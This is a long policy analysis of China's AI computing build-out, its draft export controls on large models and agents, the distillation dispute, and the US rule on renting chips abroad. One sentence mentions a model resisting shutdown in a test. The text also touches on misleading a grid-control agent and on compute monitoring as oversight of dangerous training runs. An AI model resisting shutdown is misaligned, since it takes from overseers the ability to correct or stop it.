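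The state invests directly in the chip industry. The third phase of the national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, opened in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases together. The fund buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers, so the state bears part of the loss when a factory takes years to become profitable. State banks also provide loans, and Triolo reports that some aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%.

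Cities compete with smaller sums. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for AI model vouchers, and has a separate 3-billion-yuan technology fund (廉 (2026)). Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi, has a 2-billion-yuan industry fund that had paid out 1.085 billion by June, and also subsidises computing and electricity (张 and 徐 (2026)).

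A voucher covers part of a company's bill for renting computing power. If a city pays 30%, a start-up that rents 200,000 yuan of computing power pays 140,000 yuan. In Hubei, chip designers, health companies and animation studios are among the main users. Vouchers help small firms that the biggest buyers would outbid, and they send customers to data centres that need them, but they do not add chips to the national supply. Hohhot's voucher budget is less than one thousandth of Tencent's annual investment.

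The last policy tool is a preference for domestic chips, which officials strengthened in 2025 by telling state-funded data centres to use them. A supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, at the core of one national network, runs on tens of thousands of Chinese accelerators. Guaranteed orders help young chipmakers because engineers find many faults only when customers use a chip at scale.

### What China's chipmakers can supply

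Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, reported capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to Global Times. The figure includes every type of chip SMIC makes, down to simple ones for cars and appliances, so it does not show how many AI chips the company can produce.

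Advanced chips depend on lithography, the process that prints circuits on a wafer with light. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, said the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck even as new factories raised output of ordinary chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories can print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can spoil the chip. National Business Daily (2026) reported that the Party's cyberspace commission accordingly called for both more advanced manufacturing capacity and better use of older processes in an October 2026 plan.

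Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, particularly when running models to answer users' questions, so a faster processor helps little if its memory is slow. High-bandwidth memory reduces this wait, but two South Korean companies and one American company dominate its production, and American controls restrict its sale to China. Huawei may therefore be unable to build enough Ascend chips even if it designs better ones.

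Chip design and software look stronger. Cambricon builds its chips around its own instruction set, the basic commands a processor carries out, so it does not need a foreign licence for them. Developers can already run DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Ascend systems with open-source software. Triolo told America's National Public Radio that Chinese chipmakers might begin to catch up with demand in 2027, after four years of developing replacements for tools that Washington had cut off.

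Chinese officials rank the country second in the world for computing capacity. Independent estimates agree, but put it far behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The database covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and it counted machines by location, so China's share excluded computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's capacity has more than doubled since then, but American companies have also been building fast, so this growth alone does not show that the gap has narrowed.

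### Replacing one foreign chip with several

Liu's approach uses more electricity, as an example with round, invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a foreign chip performs 3 × 10^15 operations a second and draws 1,000 watts, while a domestic chip performs a third as many and draws 600 watts. On paper, three domestic chips replace one foreign chip, but together they draw 1,800 watts.

Chips never run at full speed in practice, but better software brings them closer to it. If the foreign chip sustains 50% of its maximum speed and the domestic one 40%, replacing one foreign chip takes 3 × 50/40 = 3.75 domestic chips. The table applies this calculation to a cluster of 10,000 foreign chips. It assumes a standard three-layer network of 64-port switches and that each chip fails once every five years on average.

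| | Foreign cluster | Domestic replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 37,500 |
| Power for the chips | 10 megawatts | 22.5 megawatts |
| Network switches | about 780 | about 2,930 |
| Network links | 30,000 | 112,500 |
| Time between chip failures | 4.4 hours | 1.2 hours |

The extra 12.5 megawatts come to about 110 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.4 yuan each, they cost 44 million yuan, a modest bill for a large technology company. China can therefore use its abundant electricity to make up for its lower-quality chips. The western hubs reduce the cost further.

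Networking problems and chip failures are harder to solve with money. Every chip in a training run may have to wait for the slowest, so one broken chip can stop the other 37,499 until engineers replace it or the software works around it. Manufacturing is the tightest limit, because the replacement needs 3.75 times as many finished chips, each with its own memory, and both are already in short supply. The penalty is smaller for inference, because small groups of chips can handle many questions separately and a failure interrupts only a few questions.

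### Idle centres, duplicated projects and weak software

China has had both a shortage of computing power and unused capacity. Tencent's investment rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, less than it had planned, because for long periods it could not buy the chips it wanted. Tang Daosheng, who heads its cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had never had quite enough. Meanwhile many regional computing centres were half empty, but a company training a frontier model can make little use of a small cluster of mixed chips in a distant province.

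Local officials caused much of the waste. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that they raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone wanted the capacity. State enterprises and government agencies added to the waste by running their own machines. According to CAICT data she cites, about 28% of Chinese computing is done in the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Small installations tie up scarce chips that a large cloud company would use more fully.

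Beijing accepts this criticism. When Xi visited the computing hub of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia on 16 October 2026, he praised its growth but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, the official term for rivals ruining one another by selling the same thing at ever lower prices. Planners called for "orderly" construction in the Five-Year Plan, and in its chapter on investment they told officials to avoid building too far ahead of demand. But the same government is asking local authorities for more projects, with 4 trillion yuan in prospect, and Hohhot has said it wants to become the "computing valley of the world". Officials seeking promotion may therefore think it safer to build a new data centre than to hold back.

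Schaefer thinks the emphasis on efficiency is sensible anyway. She thinks more state money can now do little to speed up chip engineering, whereas the state can directly change where data centres are built and who uses them. Her argument holds as long as the idle chips are good enough to be worth connecting.

Weak software is the harder objection to answer. Developers still tell Triolo that they prefer Nvidia's chips, which have better tools and years of accumulated programs. CAICT's report on AI computing services (2026) lists incompatible chips among the industry's main constraints, along with slow networks and a mismatch between supply and demand. Official policy is to fund common software and route each job to a suitable chip. Tang calls that matching "a very complex optimisation problem" because it must account for how far the data has to travel and what each stage of a job requires.

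Fang Lei of Jiuzhang, a company that sells computing power, thinks customers should do the matching. He argues that they care most about cost, so they will combine several providers more efficiently than any provider could. On this view, the state should build the fast links and otherwise not intervene. Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, instead wants operators, providers, users and equipment makers to manage the resources jointly. The Plan leaves room for either approach, because it calls for both market-based operation and national scheduling in the same section.

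### Monitoring supply and monitoring training

In Western debates about AI safety, "compute governance" usually means using computing power to find and control the training of dangerous models. The idea is that a very large training run needs thousands of chips for months, which is hard to hide, and that its size is a rough early sign of what the model may be able to do. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 FLOPs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOPs to the American government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

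The Chinese word for monitoring, *jiance* (监测), can mislead foreign readers. In the Plan's section on supply, officials want national "monitoring and scheduling" to match capacity with demand more precisely. The section on regulation calls for algorithm registration, security assessments, risk monitoring and emergency response, but sets no training compute threshold for reporting or stopping a run.

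The supply network could still serve that purpose if officials changed their minds. A platform that schedules a job on 10,000 chips for 116 days has most of the information a regulator would need to spot a very large run, including who rented the chips and where they are. This information could reveal even a run spread over several provinces, which an inspector looking for one enormous building might miss. The network would not cover companies that train on their own clusters, including those most likely to train a dangerous model, because MIIT's interconnection plan covers only capacity that is open to others.

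Some Chinese experts have asked for this kind of oversight. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023, which urged governments to monitor large data centres and require registration of models above a certain level of capability. A draft AI law that Chinese legal scholars published in 2024 would have put foundation models under stricter supervision once they reached a threshold for computing power, parameters or use, but it did not specify the threshold. None of these experts can order a company to comply, and the legislature has not taken up the scholars' draft.

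Officials also have a practical reason to hesitate over setting a compute threshold. One low enough to cover today's leading Chinese models would impose paperwork and delays on the developers the programme is meant to supply, while chips are still scarce. The threshold Beijing has proposed, 10^26 FLOPs, is meant to control which Chinese models go abroad.

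## China's proposed export controls on its own AI models

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring companies to get a licence before transferring China's largest AI models abroad. MOFCOM had itself objected for years to American limits on what China may buy.

In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement No. 48, the ministries invited comments until 15 November on a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. They also imposed a binding requirement that companies register exports of those 40 technologies from that day.

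### A draft list and a duty already in force

MOFCOM has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and is separate from the controls on "dual-use" goods, such as certain minerals. New entries usually protect industries in which China leads. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, includes the battery-manufacturing technologies that MOFCOM added in July 2025. Revisions can also be political. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

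Officials had been privately discussing limits on AI models since June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) describes options that ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. MOFCOM led the talks, and Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies it consulted. The October draft is near the mild end of that range and would not ban the export of any model merely for being powerful.

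The registration duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, when a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or actual controller, and in any other case MOFCOM specifies. The company must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. It must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

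The registration requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. For example, suppose a company in Hangzhou licensed a listed model to a bank in Singapore in September and promised a new version every quarter. It would have to register before delivering the December version, even though it signed the contract before the announcement.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), MOFCOM had never before started registration while a revision was still a draft. The article suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. MOFCOM similarly says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks in the meantime.

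According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the scope of both the controls and the registration duty was still unsettled five days after the comment period closed. MOFCOM had also not yet released full details of the exemptions and simplified procedures it had promised.

### Three tests for a model's weights

The most important entry covers the "core technology" of large models. That means the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests:

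| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10^26 FLOPs | None released by 20 October 2026 |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| "Global leading" capability | In the world's top ten on a public ranking at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The compute figure is the same as in President Biden's revoked order, the abandoned AI diffusion rule and California's SB 53 law. MOFCOM says it took account of international practice.

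No Chinese developer had reached 10^26 operations by October because chips are scarce. A training run of that size would take 10,000 chips 116 days if each sustained 10^15 operations a second, but about 330 days if they averaged 35% of that speed. Few companies would tie up 10,000 scarce chips for 11 months on a model that might be out of date by the end. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take the same cluster about 66 days at the lower speed.

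Compute also understates the ability of many Chinese models because they use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Training this model on a hypothetical 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 4.3 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

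That is a good reason to count parameters too, but developers choose that number and can stop just short of 2 trillion. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and still ranks among the world's top ten, according to Rong Zhihui's 2026 article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

The size test will soon cover many more models. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) to pass 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion. MOFCOM promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but it would have to do so often to keep the list as "precise and limited" as it claims.

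The ranking test can catch strong models that the other two miss, but it is the hardest to apply. A model may qualify through its ranking in overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests it handles worldwide, safety, training efficiency "or others". The ministries do not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. ChinaTalk points out that counting requests could bring in a weaker but popular model. Counting safety could make it harder for a developer to export a model that did well in a respected safety ranking. Because the test applies at the time of export, a company might need a licence for a model in March but not in May, if better models have overtaken it by then.

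### Training data, agents and attack tools

The draft also controls models based on their training data. It would ban the export of models that companies offer as services after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal category. Models trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence. This test is separate from the one for size, so the controls can apply to a small model because of its training data. Some news reports merged the two tests.

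The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the licence requirement for models trained on important data can apply even if the data never leaves China. A hospital group that trained a model on sensitive records in Beijing and sent only the weights to a partner in Malaysia would still have to check whether the weights need a licence. A company is exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data, the data has not substantially improved core research in the field, the company has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public is also exempt. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 30 billion tokens, so the conditions about use and output matter more than the percentage.

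For AI agents, the ministries measure what the system can do. Rong lists three abilities, any one of which would make the technology subject to a licence:

| Ability | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a job into 20 or more steps with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of the steps |
| Working together | Runs 60 or more agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent needs, with 85% consistency |
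| Using tools | Works with 200 or more outside tools, picks the right one 90% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

These thresholds are lower than they look. If an agent completes each step 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake in only 12% of attempts. Customers would not trust such an agent with much, but its maker would still need a licence to export the technology. An agent's score also depends on how hard the test tasks are.

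The proposal would ban exports of high-performance agents that companies build specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The same planning software could therefore be exported with a licence when it books business travel, but not at all when it runs a power grid. The reason is presumably that a foreign government with a copy of the grid's agent could look for ways to mislead it.

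The draft divides cyber tools in a similar way. It would ban the export of AI technology that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack sensitive systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence, because defenders use it too. When Chen Yixin warned about automated attacks in September, he named only American models. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, MOFCOM is concerned that Chinese tools could reach "non-state actors or malicious entities" and be used to attack China.

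The division is clear for specialised tools, but a strong general coding model may be able to do both jobs. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at what a system can do and what they designed it for, rather than rely on its name or marketing category.

Some of the other entries concern surveillance and propaganda, including systems that detect AI-generated fakes, software that recognises people by their voices, and translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages. Restricting a fake detector makes sense from a censor's point of view, since a propagandist with a copy could revise a fake video until it passed as real. The controls on translation are harder to explain as protection against dangerous AI, and ChinaTalk groups them with the entries that mainly serve state security.

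### Does publishing the weights count as an export?

The proposed controls would apply to a model's first open-source release but not to later copying. In the question-and-answer statement issued with the announcement, MOFCOM lists open-source release among the technology exports that would qualify for "automatic licensing", a fast procedure under which a company could export almost as soon as it files. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. Moonshot, for example, would need clearance before uploading a new 3-trillion-parameter model, but people who later copied it from one website to another would not.

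The treatment of a restricted model would therefore depend on how it reaches foreigners:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software), or run a lightweight version on a device | No licence |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The company installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
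| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Someone passes on weights that are already public | No licence |

This is strange if the aim is to keep powerful models away from dangerous people. A company that releases its weights to everyone gets an automatic licence, while one that installs the same model for a single bank in Frankfurt has to go through the full procedure. TC260 had warned of the dangers of open release only a month earlier.

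The result makes more sense as a way to protect trade secrets. A developer that publishes its weights has already given them away in return for users and reputation, but a foreign customer with a private copy of a closed model might study it or pass it to a competitor. Of the four models above the size threshold, Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is the most clearly affected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could meet the ranking test, but its weights are already public.

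Export controls can still apply to what a developer keeps private after publishing a model's weights, which usually includes the training data, the code that prepares it and the training code. Moonshot could let anyone download Kimi K3 and still need a licence to sell a foreign laboratory the unpublished methods it used to train the model.

MOFCOM's registration form also suggests that the ministry considers publication an export. The form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. Developers have already acted on that reading. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The site was relaying Yuyuan Tantian, a state broadcaster's account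 that had campaigned against the H20 chip and had an interest in showing that registration causes no trouble.

An automatic licence is a light burden only as long as officials keep granting it automatically. Until October, a developer could upload its weights without telling MOFCOM. Now the ministry should learn of each listed model before its release, and the final catalogue would give it a legal way to delay that release. Kendra Schaefer has predicted that Beijing would suddenly halt open releases after a serious accident, and this system would make such a halt much easier.

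But the system is poorly designed for finding a dangerous model beforehand. Companies must mainly register the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its price, so officials will learn who receives a model but not whether it resisted shutdown in a test. The system does not cover models that stay inside China.

Akin reads the exemption for public technology as covering every AI entry, including the banned ones, which leaves another gap. A Chinese company could not lawfully publish a banned malware generator, because the automatic licence is only for restricted technologies. But if somebody published it anyway, the catalogue would no longer control it.

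### Manus, and engineers who leave

Beijing wrote the draft soon after the Manus case showed how easily an AI company could leave China. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, became well known in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and use its technology in products such as the Meta AI assistant.

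Several Chinese ministries began an investigation in less than two weeks, and in April 2026 the planning commission's investment-review office blocked the purchase of Manus. Manus said in August that it had ended the arrangement and would operate independently again. Rong reports that a Fudan University institute mocked this way of moving abroad as "bathing", meaning a company washes off its Chinese origins before selling itself.

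In the Manus case, China had to use its investment-review powers on a company that was by then based in another country. ChinaTalk argues that the new registration trigger for a change of owner or controller "effectively codifies the Manus case", and that moving a company's legal home would no longer put it beyond Chinese law. The ministries probably intend this, but the trigger covers only "technology within China". A company that had already moved its engineers and code to Singapore could argue that its technology was no longer in China.

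The rules might have applied to Manus earlier. A company that transfers intellectual property to its Singapore affiliate is transferring ownership abroad and must register, even if no buyer has appeared. Under the final catalogue, an agent that met the performance tests would need a licence at that stage. Officials would not have to unwind a finished sale, and the foreign buyer would find out sooner that it might not get the technology. The rules are less clear on smaller investments, and The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority stakes among the open questions.

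Export licensing is harder to apply to people than to code. The catalogue lists methods of training a model, but an engineer who knows them can take a job at a foreign laboratory without transferring ownership, signing a licence or selling a company, so none of the three specific registration triggers applies. The authorities have relied on less formal measures. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. New State Council rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, work through companies. Rong describes their purpose as controlling AI firms' "bodies and equity", while the catalogue defines which technologies count as core national assets.

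Restricting people's movement to protect knowledge has serious drawbacks. Researchers who may not travel can't easily attend conferences where foreign colleagues explain their methods, and talented students may leave the country before they become important enough to be restricted. The restrictions could also hinder the exchanges on AI safety that Chinese officials say they want.

### The dispute over distillation

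China and the United States also disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model can acquire some of the stronger one's skills with much less computing power and without access to its weights. This weakens any compute threshold, because the FLOPs used to train the stronger model don't count towards the new one.

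The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. American officials accused the company of distilling leading American models and threatened investigations and sanctions for "theft of US intellectual property". On 27 July, MOFCOM replied that Washington was politicising trade and technology and smearing Chinese companies on groundless pretexts (translated in Sinocism, 2026). In its introduction to another translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), CSET calls this the Chinese government's first direct response. According to CSET, MOFCOM flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that developers in both countries commonly use the technique.

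On 8 September, three US security agencies widened the accusation, alleging "industrial-scale" distillation by six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. MOFCOM again defended distillation as a common practice.

The two parts of the Chinese defence are consistent but answer different complaints. Developers everywhere distil models, especially to make small versions of their own large ones, and that is legitimate. The American complaint is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service, and showing that the technique is widespread does not answer it. American officials, however, have not shown how much of China's progress comes from distillation. One told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

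Announcement No. 48 is consistent with the Chinese position. The draft would control a model's weights and methods but not its outputs. Foreigners could query a restricted Chinese model through an API without an export licence, so the draft would not stop an American company from collecting the answers and training on them. This suits a country whose developers are more often catching up than being copied, and Beijing's view could change if they took the lead. American companies keep their leading models closed, so others copy them mainly through their outputs.

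### Security or industrial policy

MOFCOM says the AI entries are mainly a security measure to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It uses the Framework's categories of "inherent" and "derivative" risks. It also calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors disagrees, telling The Straits Times that Beijing has chosen industries in which China has a growing advantage.

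The entries support both the security and the industrial explanations. Malicious code, core data and agents in defence systems are plainly security matters. The controls on AI chip design, memory chips and the software that connects clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators are easier to understand as protection for industry. A better way of scheduling chips could save a foreign competitor years of work, but it could not be used to attack a power station. The controls on solar technologies in the same announcement also suggest industrial protection, although MOFCOM cites the technologies' use in spacecraft and unmanned equipment.

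Party doctrine does not separate preventing misuse from protecting a commercial lead. ChinaTalk quotes Xi telling a Party study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security" because it safeguards core technologies. An official who accepts this can call the loss of a chip design a security risk without claiming that anyone will use it as a weapon. The distinction still matters to foreigners, because a government that fears misuse might agree with Washington on how to handle dangerous models, while one guarding a commercial lead has less reason to.

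The proposed exceptions also serve foreign policy. Members of the Beijing-backed World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier access to technology for training, sharing and joint rule-making. Lian Jye Su of Omdia suggests that Beijing may be responding to Western countries' demands for control over their own technology, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The Vietnamese newspaper also cites a US precedent from June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Washington later lifted the order. It was stricter than the Chinese draft in one respect, because MOFCOM would let foreigners use even the most capable models as a service.

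### What developers stand to lose

Chinese developers have a lot at stake, because they won foreign users by releasing their models openly, despite having fewer chips. MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, and it appears to have done so, since open release, cloud services abroad, chip production in foreign factories and joint research with foreign resources would all qualify for easier treatment.

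Companies that sell private installations have the most to lose. A foreign bank or government that distrusts a Chinese API may still buy a Chinese model it can run on its own machines, but the draft offers no automatic licence for such sales. An American or European supplier that needs no such permission could promise delivery sooner. The uncertainty could also change when companies release models. ChinaTalk notes that they have a reason to publish their largest models before the catalogue becomes final, which would leave less time for testing.

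Foreign developers who build on Chinese models may lose access to later versions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian companies that cannot be sure about future releases, overseas installation or commercial use. They can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but models become outdated quickly, and a company that has adapted its product to one family of models needs the next version. Gradient Flow does not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advises companies that rely on one to keep a backup provider.

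## The US rule on rented computing power and China's response

Chinese AI developers also depend on foreign suppliers, because they train many of their best models on American chips rented in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop most of this renting. Beijing objected at once, and it had leverage because Chinese companies make most of the world's rare-earth magnets and supply several other materials that American manufacturers need.

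### Why Chinese companies rent chips abroad

American controls on AI chips initially focused on where the chips were sent. In October 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, barred companies from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not say whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity exports nothing, because it sends the user no goods, software or technology.

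Chinese companies took this as permission. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this deal and counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

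Renting partly suited Beijing, because developers could train on better chips in Malaysia while officials were limiting imports of the H200, and no foreign hardware entered Chinese networks. But developers had to send their data abroad, and their access to computing power depended on what Washington allowed foreign data centres to do.

BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned much of this business, at least where a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre's chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but Congress had not enacted it when BIS issued the 2026 rule, so a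 data centre owner could argue in court that BIS lacked the power to issue it.

### What the rule covers, and the sum behind the limit

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre will give a Chinese-owned company a "significant volume" of computing power. The same applies to companies from about two dozen other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power.

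TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that reach 12 million TPP |
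|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |

News reports gave different counts because they converted the limit into different chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives 750 H100s or H200s, the result of rounding each chip's performance up to 16,000. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips", a count consistent with the B200.

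The limit is very low for training. A company with 760 H100s running at 35% of full speed would need about two years and five months to complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest Chinese runs so far. Tencent's Japanese deal comes to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between sites that work together. For example, 500 H100s in Malaysia and 300 in Indonesia are each below 12 million TPP, but if the two sites share workloads, BIS counts them together, at about 12.6 million, and the supplier needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the licence requirement can also arise after the chips are delivered. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers must get a licence before it gives a Chinese company access above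 the limit. Lin's VOA report *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026) says that, under the December guidance, centres already providing such access have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on illegally. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and export bans against countries that tolerate evasion.

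The rule has two large gaps. A Chinese company can still rent chips in a data centre in Virginia, though Washington could more easily cut it off there. BIS also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a user sees. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites linked to Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets about 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance recommends videos on a vast scale, but it also trains leading AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. An inspector would therefore have to know what each cluster was running as well as who rented it.

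### How much rented and smuggled computing power China has

Before the rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would be rented overseas and another 7% would come from smuggled chips, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, IFP measured Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. It expected the total to grow from 4.6 million in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and the rented part to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, or 32% of the total.

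Other estimates look different, partly because they describe different dates.

| Estimate | Date | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | 2026 | 1 million of 4.6 million (22%) | Not reported separately |
| IFP forecast | End of 2027 | 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32%) | 7% |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About a fifth of all computing power, and a third of what can train the most advanced models | Not estimated separately |
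| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Not estimated separately | 660,000, about a third |

IFP and ChinaTalk thus agree on the position in 2026. The smuggling figures are harder to reconcile. Seven per cent of 8.8 million is about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already delivered slightly more than that two years earlier, though its 90% confidence range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and news investigations, then allowed for undetected smuggling.

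IFP's method involved some guesswork. For an earlier estimate, reported in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), it assumed that in 2026 smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to produce, or 276,000 chips. If it made a similar assumption for 2027, the 7% depends on the assumed smuggling rate as much as on any evidence. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave a total with confidence only to within a factor of ten.

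Rented capacity should be easier to count, because data centres are large and their owners publish some of their plans. Of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, 94% is at three sites in Johor. That concentration also makes the rule easier to enforce, since American officials could affect most of this capacity by monitoring those sites.

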